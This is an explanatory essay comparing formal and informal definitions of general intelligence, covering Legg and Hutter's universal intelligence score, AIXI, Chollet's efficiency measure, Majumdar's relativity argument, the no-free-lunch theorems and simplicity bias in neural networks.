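*AI Must Embrace Specialization* restates the argument more carefully. It distinguishes two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an average educated adult can do many things, such as plan, move about, see and think abstractly. The other is that people can specialize in almost anything, so humanity includes doctors, plumbers and mathematicians. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality as the range of human abilities and then find that humans have it. They consider the second better because it concerns adaptation, but they say people adapt well only to the sorts of tasks they evolved to handle.

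In response to Hassabis, LeCun and his coauthors distinguish Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence from Hassabis's concept of general intelligence and deny that people have either. They argue that people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems because human memory, time and attention are finite.

This shows that they aren't confusing the terms, but it doesn't refute Hassabis. He uses "general intelligence" to mean an ability that people would have given enough time and memory, so an argument about people who lack time and memory doesn't address it. Goldfeder and colleagues are rejecting the idealization. They say that even if brains were approximately Turing complete, asking what brains could do under ideal conditions would miss the point. That is a reasonable view of what a definition of intelligence should be for, and they defend it by setting out what a useful definition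 needs.

They give three requirements and apply them to well-known definitions of AGI and intelligence.

| Requirement | What it means | A definition that fails, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The goal must be possible in theory | Legg and Hutter's, because nothing finite can perform strongly in every computable environment |
| Internally consistent | Anything called "general" must really be general | Hassabis's, because it covers only the cognitive tasks that people can do |
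| Assessable | There must be a clear way to measure progress | OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", because the list of tasks to test keeps growing |

To show that full generality isn't feasible, they appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems and to a simpler argument about energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This holds if every task needs separate effort, but many tasks share a method. A child who learns how to add two numbers can then do infinitely many sums without further learning. The energy argument works for unrelated tasks, including most of the patternless functions in LeCun's count, but it doesn't show how far a system could get by learning methods that many tasks share.

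The first two requirements together rule out every definition of general intelligence. If a definition covers every task, the paper rejects it as infeasible. If it covers fewer, the paper rejects it as inconsistent, since "general" would then apply to something limited. This result depends on reading "general" as "covering everything", a reading Hassabis rejected. People don't normally use the word so strictly. For example, doctors who treat a wide range of illnesses are called general practitioners even though they send patients elsewhere for heart surgery.

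Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are quibbling about a word. They reply that a word's meaning matters a great deal when it names the goal of an entire field. Researchers who believe that human intelligence is general may try to copy it, and so neglect valuable tasks that people can't do. This is a sound practical reason not to treat human ability as a ceiling, and it would apply even if human intelligence were general in Hassabis's sense.

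### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In place of AGI, the paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task that people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It wouldn't need to start with every skill, so long as it could learn the ones it needed. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills rather than by a checklist of abilities, because the number of possible skills has no limit and no list of tests could be complete.

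They think a system could become adaptable in this way through self-supervised learning, in which it learns to predict hidden parts of its data, such as the missing half of a video. This requires no human labels, so the system can pick up general knowledge from almost any data with some structure. They add that a world model would let it try out actions in simulation before taking them, which should help with tasks it has never practised. LeCun's company builds world models, so he has a commercial interest in a goal that favours them, though the paper says that SAI doesn't require any particular design.

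SAI resembles Hassabis's idea of generality more than the paper's title suggests. Both depend on the ability to learn, and a system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would satisfy Hassabis's description of AGI once it had learned to do so. But SAI is judged by how fast a system learns, whereas Hassabis allows as much time as necessary, and SAI also includes tasks beyond human ability. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect such a system to consist of specialized parts, and predict that specialist AI will outperform generalists.

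The proposal depends heavily on "utility". Its definition of SAI covers tasks outside the human range only if they have utility, which excludes an endless supply of useless tasks. Without this limit, SAI would have to handle the same patternless functions LeCun cites against human generality, and would be as infeasible as the definitions the paper rejects. Yet Goldfeder and colleagues admit they haven't defined utility or explained how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and agreement across society as possible standards but leave the choice to others, because they consider it largely separate from their argument.

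A measure of adaptability has to account for the range of tasks a system can learn as well as its speed. Suppose one system can learn any of ten tasks in an hour, while another can learn any of a thousand in a day. Speed alone favours the first, but most people would call the second more adaptable. How much more depends on what the other 990 tasks are worth. Until someone decides that, SAI does not meet the paper's own requirement that a goal be assessable.

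LeCun counts every possible function when he calls human intelligence specialized, but only the useful ones when he sets a goal for machines. To apply the second standard to people, he would have to estimate how many useful tasks are beyond human reach. Neither his count nor the paper includes such an estimate.

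## How formal definitions separate universal from general intelligence

LeCun's count gives every possible function equal weight, so every finite system scores close to zero. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, also considered infinitely many tasks, but they gave simpler tasks more weight, which makes it possible to rank agents. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that sentence into a formula.

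### Legg and Hutter's score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased towards heads, it should switch to two once it has seen enough tosses. Nobody tells the agent what to aim for, so it has to learn from the rewards.

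An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted total of its rewards in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any sequence of past events.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.
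- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights have to differ because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests reward people for using this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

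*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One reason for caution is that the weights don't reflect how often anyone encounters each environment, so an agent could score well and still be bad at the tasks people need done.

Suppose only three environments existed, each far less complex than a real one would be. Two programs act in them: a specialist that plays chess and does almost nothing useful elsewhere, and a generalist that learns simple patterns.

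| The environment pays for | K(μ) | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the same button every time | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alternating between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Winning at chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.0156, or about 0.053. The generalist scores 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.0016, or about 0.327. An agent that earned the full reward everywhere would score 0.391. Playing chess perfectly adds little to the specialist's score because chess takes a longer program to describe.

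Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They rank it below a very basic program that records which rewards followed each action and usually repeats the action that worked best. That program can't learn to alternate between two buttons because it doesn't consider its last action. A version that remembers its last two actions can learn to do this, so it ranks higher.

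Every agent scores above 0 and below 1 on Legg and Hutter's scale, because some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any. A person therefore has some universal intelligence without being perfect at anything. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people have universal intelligence, but they describe it as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. An agent with that ability would score very high on Legg and Hutter's scale, and people could lack it and still have a respectable score.

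Legg and Hutter didn't know how high a person would score. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about complex ones, because much of the brain processes sensory information and is therefore "quite specialized". They wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might beat people. Legg had described the brain in LeCun's terms 18 years before the two men argued about it.

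The patternless functions in LeCun's count hardly affect the ranking, because any two agents with good memories would do about equally well on them.

Legg and Hutter also leave computing power out of the score. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Hassabis similarly allows for "enough time and memory", but he also allows for enough data, whereas Legg and Hutter's score penalizes slow learners. In one of their environments, the available reward halves every round, so if an agent takes ten rounds to spot the pattern, more than 99.9 per cent of the reward has gone by then.

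### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that would get the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It extends Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, to choosing actions. On each turn it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its environment and rules out those that conflict with what has happened so far.
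2. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
3. It works out what each program would do in response to every possible course of action, and takes the first step of the course with the highest expected reward.

No computer can do this. To check whether a program fits the evidence, AIXI needs the program's output, but some programs run forever without producing any. No algorithm can always distinguish these from programs that are merely slow, because that would solve the halting problem. Even without that obstacle, the third step would take far too much computation. With four possible actions and ten possible responses to each, planning twenty turns ahead means considering 40^20 futures, or about 10^32.

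AIXI can have the highest score and still fail badly in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note after a yes and keeps it after a no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed on the evidence, even though that choice sometimes fails.

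A specialized system can also outperform AIXI in the domain it was built for. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which nobody would want AIXI to operate because it would have to learn the many things Google's driving system already knows about roads. Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

No agent can be universally competent, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose that in one environment, pressing the left button on the first turn earns the full reward and pressing the right one earns nothing, then or later. In another, the buttons are swapped. The agent gets no clue before its first press, so it can't do as well as possible in both. If "general" meant universally competent, nothing could be general, so Hassabis needs a weaker meaning.

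### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine, like changing programming languages, alters complexities by only a limited number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. A difference of 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of about 10^30.

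Changing the reference machine can easily reverse the ranking in the earlier example. On a machine with a built-in instruction for chess, the complexity of chess might fall to 2 and that of the two button games rise to 5 and 6. The specialist would then score about 0.255 and the generalist about 0.066, although neither would behave differently.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can have an arbitrarily large effect on an agent's score. In one of their examples, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the full reward for ever, or to "hell", where it gets none. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. They also show that for any computable behaviour,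 including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the maximum score.

AIXI itself can go wrong in the same way. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that makes AIXI expect hell if it departs from a fixed routine. AIXI then follows the routine as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so, and never finds out that its expectation of hell was wrong. Prediction doesn't have this problem because a forecaster sees what happened whether or not the forecast was right, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

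The usual reply is that these machines are contrived and that people should use a natural one. Legg and Hutter had already suggested in 2007 limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and they expected that switching between simple machines would do little to change the ranking of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the machines that other machines can imitate with the shortest programs, and found that the calculation has no stable answer.

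Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it can run an ordinary machine's programs with a short translator, and an ordinary machine can run its programs with a short translator too. This doesn't settle which machine is ordinary, and it would still allow some bad choices. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that makes AIXI stick to a routine unless the expected reward falls below a thousandth needs a translator of only ten bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends largely on how complicated the routine is, and "do nothing" is a very simple routine.

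The reply works well enough against absurd rankings, since nobody would knowingly choose a reference machine that gives high scores to doing nothing. It helps less when comparing a person with an AI model that is better at some tasks and worse at others, because two sensible reference machines might produce different rankings. Hutter, who helped create the score, now describes it with Leike as "entirely subjective".

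### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition with a narrower range. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far each task differed from what it had already met. Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence, because a designer can produce as much of it as necessary by building in knowledge or supplying more practice.

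For example, one program might start with an expert's strategy for a card game and play a million practice games, while another starts with only basic information about cards and plays fifty. If they end up equally good at the game, Chollet would call the second more intelligent.

Chollet's definition and Legg and Hutter's disagree about whether a gigantic look-up table could be intelligent. Leike and Hutter show that a finite table listing AIXI's first moves in every situation could score almost as highly as AIXI, provided later rewards count for less and less. Legg and Hutter's definition measures only how well an agent performs, whether it reasons or looks up answers. On Chollet's definition, the table would have enormous skill but no intelligence, because all its skill was there at the start. The table also weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' objection that Legg and Hutter's goal is impossible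 in theory, since a finite system could get close to the highest score, even though nobody could ever build it.

Chollet thinks that any measure of intelligence applies only to a particular range of tasks, and for general AI he chooses the human range. Efficiency is comparable only between systems that start with similar knowledge, so he wants AI systems to start with the basic knowledge that people have. His test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids, and solving them requires little more than ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry. He accepts that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms, though it is one only if "general" must mean "without limits".

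Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, point out that general intelligence need not resemble the human kind, and that a test built around a human-centred range could miss ways in which a system surpasses people. They also suspect that familiarity with human visual habits, such as using colour to mark categories, helps on Chollet's puzzles.

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but widen the range of tasks. On their definition, an agent is more intelligent if it can achieve more varied goals in more varied worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. They include only worlds with some regularity, because in a completely random world there is nothing to learn. This excludes LeCun's patternless functions without limiting intelligence to human tasks. But Pfister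 and Jud don't say how to measure variety or efficiency, so their definition can't yet be used to rank agents.

Pfister and Jud also consider computing power, which Chollet's definition leaves out. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI at an estimated computing cost of $346,000, and they attribute its success to trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

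### Generality up to a level of difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated generality from ability in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric* (2021). They argue that an agent with limited resources can't succeed at everything, so generality should mean succeeding at all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty.

Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty, with the same number of tasks at each. One agent solves every task up to level five and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level. They have the same overall ability because they solve the same number of tasks, but the first is more general because it fails only on hard tasks, while the second fails on some very easy ones. So an agent can be highly general but not very capable, or highly capable but not very general.

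Under this definition of "general", losing to a chess computer isn't evidence that people lack generality. The computer may be solving problems that are too hard for people. LeCun would have to show that people fail at some tasks that are no harder than others they do easily.

Moravec's paradox may provide such cases, depending on how one measures difficulty. If difficulty means the amount of computation a task takes, people do well at some hard tasks and badly at some easy ones, so they are not very general. If it means the proportion of people who fail, human abilities look much more general, because the scale was built from human performance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scale matters a great deal.

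Complexity offers a scale that doesn't depend on how people perform. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published a test of letter sequences. They calculated the difficulty of each sequence from the length and running time of the programs that produce it. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter reported that the test gave sensible results when people took it, but criticized it because it only required people to spot patterns and never to act.

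### The human adult as the standard

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of results on human intelligence tests. They divide cognition into ten broad abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, memory and vision, each worth a tenth of the total. The definition implies that general intelligence doesn't require universality, since an AI that matched an educated adult in all ten abilities would qualify however badly it did at tasks no adult can do.

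Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in a *Nature* commentary (2026) that general intelligence doesn't require universality, perfection or a human way of thinking, according to Johnson's report for the University of California. No individual can do every cognitive task, and people can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues look for breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They conclude that large language models already have general intelligence.

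Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence, but that people can recognize clear cases. A human being has it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. Unlike Chollet's definition, the argument disregards the speed of learning, on the grounds that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

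Chen and colleagues support Hassabis's use of the word, but they don't answer LeCun. In a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quoted in a comment on Daily Nous, they assume that people have general intelligence. They call the view that nobody has it, which is almost exactly LeCun's, "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

Easwaran also questioned the step from universal computation to intelligence, which Hassabis's argument depends on. A universal Turing machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, so if intelligence includes responding in good time, the imitation may be less intelligent than the original. Another commenter, Daniel Story, found it unclear which tasks Chen and colleagues mean to include. They begin with nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, but they call the objection that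 language models have no bodies biased towards humans.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, makes a distinction similar to Hassabis's. It describes human intelligence as "not universal", because people can't learn to do everything that is physically possible, but as far more general than that of the chess computer Deep Blue. This view treats generality as a matter of degree. It is easier to defend than Hassabis's claim that brains can in principle learn anything computable, because it only requires that people can learn a much wider range of things than Deep Blue can.

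### Generality relative to tasks and resources

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that all such definitions leave out something essential. In his view, calling a system "general" has no definite meaning until the speaker names a distribution of tasks and a budget for computing power, memory, examples, time and any outside tools.

Majumdar considers three common one-sentence definitions of AGI. "Human-level intelligence" fails, in his view, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed which tasks to compare. "Universal problem solving" either includes impossible problems, such as the halting problem, or excludes them by restricting the range of problems, in which case the definition depends entirely on the restriction. He rejects "the ability to learn any task" because of the no-free-lunch theorems.

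He replaces them with nine conditions, all relative to the chosen tasks and budget. The first, breadth, requires a system to reach a set standard on a large enough share of the tasks, say 95 per cent. Others require it to adapt after limited practice, benefit from earlier tasks and cope with small changes.

To show that generality is relative, Majumdar takes a system that does better at one task than another. The system can pass if the task distribution contains only the first task, but it fails if the distribution contains only the second. The proof is correct, but a single task is a strange test of generality. The proof doesn't show that the verdict would change between two broad and reasonable collections of tasks.

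A second theorem states that if a system fails at even one task, changing the distribution to make that task common enough will cause the system to fail the breadth condition. Majumdar says the change can be arbitrarily small, but his proof requires it to be larger than the failure rate the condition allows. With a 95 per cent standard, a system that never failed on the original tasks would still pass until the new distribution gave more than 5 per cent of its weight to tasks it couldn't do. A small change is therefore enough only for systems already close to the limit.

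Gangloff and Hůla's experiments are a more realistic example of relativity, because whether a model like theirs can handle "new rules" depends on which new rules the test contains. They trained small models on 500 sets of Sudoku-like puzzles, each set with its own rules. A model given the rules in symbols solved 99 per cent of puzzles that combined familiar rules in new ways. But on new rules whose parts had never appeared together in training, a model given the symbols did worse than one given no information about the rules.

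Majumdar shows that a system required to do well under every distribution of tasks must succeed at every task. A distribution could consist entirely of the system's worst task, so the system's guaranteed performance is its performance on that task. This requirement is close to universal competence, which explains why it is so easy to confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, the two ideas Hassabis separates.

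Hassabis can avoid specifying a distribution of tasks only because he allows unlimited resources. A system that could eventually learn every computable task would succeed at whichever one it faced. Once time and memory are limited, he has to say which tasks matter. LeCun specifies both a distribution and a resource limit in his count, weighting every function equally and limiting storage to that of one brain. Majumdar's framework can be used to state each man's conditions explicitly, but not to decide whose conditions a system should have to meet to be called "general".

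### The definitions compared

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by their range of tasks and by whether they concern learning tasks or doing them. The table also shows the resources each definition allows and whether people count as general. Bakshi's definition in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) would belong in Hassabis's row, because it describes general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given sufficient time and information. Bakshi presents this as Legg and Hutter's idea refined by Chollet's, but allowing "sufficient time" removes the efficiency that Chollet wanted to measure.

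| Definition | Range of tasks | Learning or performance | Resources allowed | Are people general? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more | Performance, including learning along the way | Unlimited computing power, but slow learning loses reward | To some unknown degree |
| Chollet | For general AI, the human range | Learning | Starting knowledge and experience count against the system | Yes, in a limited sense |
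| Pfister and Jud | All worlds with some regularity | Learning | Less knowledge and greater efficiency count in its favour | To a degree |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Any set of tasks ranked by difficulty | Performance | Whatever the test allows | To a degree that depends on the difficulty scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities of an educated adult | Mostly performance | Whatever the tests allow | Yes, because an educated adult is the standard |
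| Chen and colleagues | Nearly all cognitive tasks that people can do | Performance | No limit on training or efficiency | Yes, by assumption |
| Majumdar | Whatever distribution the speaker names | Both | Whatever budget the speaker names | Undefined until the speaker names both |
| Hassabis | All computable tasks | Learning | Enough time, memory and data | Yes |
| LeCun | All possible functions, equally weighted | Both | The finite memory, time and attention of a real person | No |

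## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

If every possible problem counts equally, as in LeCun's calculation, no learning method is better than any other. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved this for learning from examples in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). In 1997 he and William Macready proved a similar result about searching for the best of many options. Hassabis and LeCun both accept these "no-free-lunch" theorems but draw different conclusions from them.

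### The theorem about learning

The theorem concerns only the cases a learner has not yet seen, and a small example shows why it holds. The learner described earlier had seen five of the eight outputs of a three-bit Boolean function and had to guess the outputs for 100, 101 and 111. Eight functions fit those five outputs. For each missing output, four of these functions give 0 and four give 1, so either guess is right for four of the eight.

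The table shows how many of the three guesses are right for each possible function. One learner follows Rule A (at least two of the bits are 1), another follows Rule B (the middle bit and at least one neighbour are 1), and a contrarian always guesses the opposite of Rule A.

| True outputs for 100, 101, 111 | Rule A guesses 0, 1, 1 | Rule B guesses 0, 0, 1 | Contrarian guesses 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
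| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Every learner gets 12 out of 24 right, or 50 per cent. The proof doesn't depend on what the five known outputs are, so it also holds for the other 31 sets of outputs the learner might have seen. Over all 256 functions, every learner therefore averages 50 per cent on unseen inputs. If a function could give any of ten outputs instead of two, the average would be 10 per cent.

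Learners can differ on the inputs they have already seen. One that remembers its five examples averages 6.5 correct out of 8 over the whole function, while one that ignores them averages 4. The result also depends on how the guesses are scored. Wolpert showed that some learners have an advantage if the penalty is the squared error. A learner that always answers "one half" then has a penalty of 0.25 each time, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5, even though the first has no more information about the function.

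The theorem has some odd consequences. Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, setting aside some of the data and picking the method that predicts it best. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible functions, the two do equally well on new cases. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which a learner sees a million 1s in a row and has to predict the next digit. If all sequences are equally likely, 0 is as good a guess as 1.

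### The theorem about search

In a search problem, the learner chooses where to look next and tries to find a good result quickly. Suppose a prospector has three sites, each of which may or may not contain gold, so there are eight possible arrangements. She first finds gold on dig one in four of them, on dig two in two, and on dig three in one. The remaining arrangement has no gold. These figures are the same for every order of digging, even if she decides where to dig next only after seeing the result of the last dig.

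The same holds for any number of sites and any measure of success, provided the prospector never digs in the same place twice. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of looking for the lowest point in a landscape. If every arrangement of heights is equally likely, a method that always heads downhill does no better on average than one that always heads uphill. In most of those landscapes, the height of one point is unrelated to the height of the next, so there are no sustained slopes to follow.

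### What Hassabis and LeCun conclude

The theorem goes further than Hassabis's concession that every finite system must specialize. A computer with unlimited time and memory would still average 50 per cent on the three missing outputs, because the five known ones do not determine them. Limited resources are a separate reason to specialize.

The theorem does not conflict with Hassabis's definition of general intelligence, because he allows a learner enough data as well as enough time and memory. The theorem limits only what a learner can infer from part of the evidence. A learner that has seen and remembered all eight outputs of a three-bit function will get them all right. Functions with infinitely many inputs raise further difficulties.

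Goldfeder and colleagues go further, arguing that definitions of AGI that claim true generality "fall prey" to the theorem because no single algorithm works best for every problem. This is a good argument against universal competence, but Hassabis never claimed that people have such competence.

To rule out general intelligence in a weaker sense, Goldfeder and colleagues would need to average evenly over all problems. That would also undermine their case for specialization, because specialists score 50 per cent on that average too. A specialist has an advantage only if the problems it is built for come up more often than in an even average, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept. But once some problems are likelier than others, the theorem no longer prevents a single learner from doing well on a wide range of the likely ones.

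Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, made a similar argument in a 2022 interview. He agreed with LeCun that an AI that is good at literally everything is mathematically impossible. He added that the proof covers all possible tasks, not just those people care about, and that people show that a good deal of generality is possible. He still doubted that one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic and chat about a visit to a grandparent. He cited Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, which seemed to gain more from training on related tasks than from training on everything. The theorem does not settle whether such a system can be built, which is an engineering question.

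*Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to the interview, anticipated Hassabis's distinction. It argues that the "general" in AGI means "general as in not specific", as in a remark that Boston generally has nice weather, which one rainy day does not refute. The word does not mean "general as in universal", as in a general proof of a theorem, which must cover every case.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorems as uninteresting, arguing that people need an intelligence that performs well in most environments, not all. But if each function counts equally, no learner performs well on most of them either. With 1,000 unseen inputs, any learner scores between 45 and 55 per cent on more than 99.8 per cent of the possible functions. A better reply is that people need an intelligence that performs well in most of the environments they are likely to meet.

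### When some problems are likelier than others

Wolpert never claimed that all problems are equally likely in the real world. He uses the even average as a mathematical tool. His more basic result is that a method's expected performance is a weighted sum:

expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f), added up over every function f

P(f) is the probability that f is the function the learner faces. The performance figures depend only on the method, and the probabilities depend only on the world. A method does well if it performs best on the most probable functions. Wolpert calls such a method "aligned" with the distribution.

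Suppose that, of the eight functions in the table, Rule A and Rule B are each ten times as likely as any of the other six. The learner that follows Rule A and the one that follows Rule B then each get 73 per cent of their guesses right on average, while the contrarian gets 27 per cent. The first two learners beat chance whichever of the two rules is true, because the rules agree on two of the three missing outputs.

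If instead each of the other six functions were ten times as likely as Rule A or Rule B, the contrarian would get 60 per cent and the learner that follows Rule A only 40. The probabilities would still be uneven, but they would favour a different method. Wolpert therefore insists that anyone defending a method must say how real problems are distributed and why that suits the method, not just that the distribution is uneven. He also proved that all methods are equal when averaged over every possible distribution, instead of every possible function.

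In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed a distribution that gives functions with low Kolmogorov complexity a higher probability, and proved that some methods are better than others under it. Wolpert replied that they had assumed a particular distribution, which his theorems allow. He is right about the logic, but whether the assumption is good depends partly on what real data are like.

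### One learner for many kinds of data

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data from very different fields are alike in that short programs can describe them. They used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to compress LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, and a large collection of Amazon reviews. They then shuffled the data and compressed them again.

| Data | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
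|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (audio) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

Shuffling data keeps the same symbols but destroys their order, so any difference in compressed size between the original and the shuffled version must come from patterns in the order. The reviews compressed to less than half the size of the shuffled version. The audio shrank by only 14 per cent, though a program designed for sound might have compressed it further. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the probability of random text compressing as far as the reviews did is less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

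A model that predicts data can also be used to compress them. Take a million yes-or-no labels, such as whether each flight in a set was late. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 90 per cent each time and is right nine times out of ten. A programmer could then use short codes for expected answers and long codes for surprises, storing the labels in about 469,000 bits plus the bits needed for the model. Random labels almost never allow such a saving. Goldblum and colleagues use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem: on a large enough set of random labels, no model of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing. By the same argument, a small model can learn to predict the labels well only if they are compressible.

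Goldblum and colleagues next tested whether a network built for one kind of data could learn another. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. The networks predicted the labels well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, unlike those in the photographs such networks are designed for. The researchers also calculated an upper limit on the networks' errors from how far they could compress the trained networks. This limit was close to the measured errors, so a preference for simple rules could account for most of the networks' success.

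This result is relevant to LeCun's example of a scrambled optic nerve. Even without its special advantage, a convolutional network still has a broader bias toward simple rules and can learn. But the tables were far simpler than human sight, so the experiment does not show that a brain could learn to see through a scrambled nerve.

Language models have a similar bias toward simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured the complexity of each sequence by the shortest formula that produced it, and found that the probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did.

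GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so they also tested untrained copies of GPT-2 with random settings and used them to generate a million ten-bit strings. Strings that repeat a short unit, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, came up far more often than chance would produce. The untrained networks could also predict the next bit of a string better than chance if the string was simple enough. But Teney (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that this preference depends on components that engineers choose, such as the function each unit applies to its input, and is not inherent to neural networks. The networks' designers therefore supplied part of the bias, whether or not they meant to.

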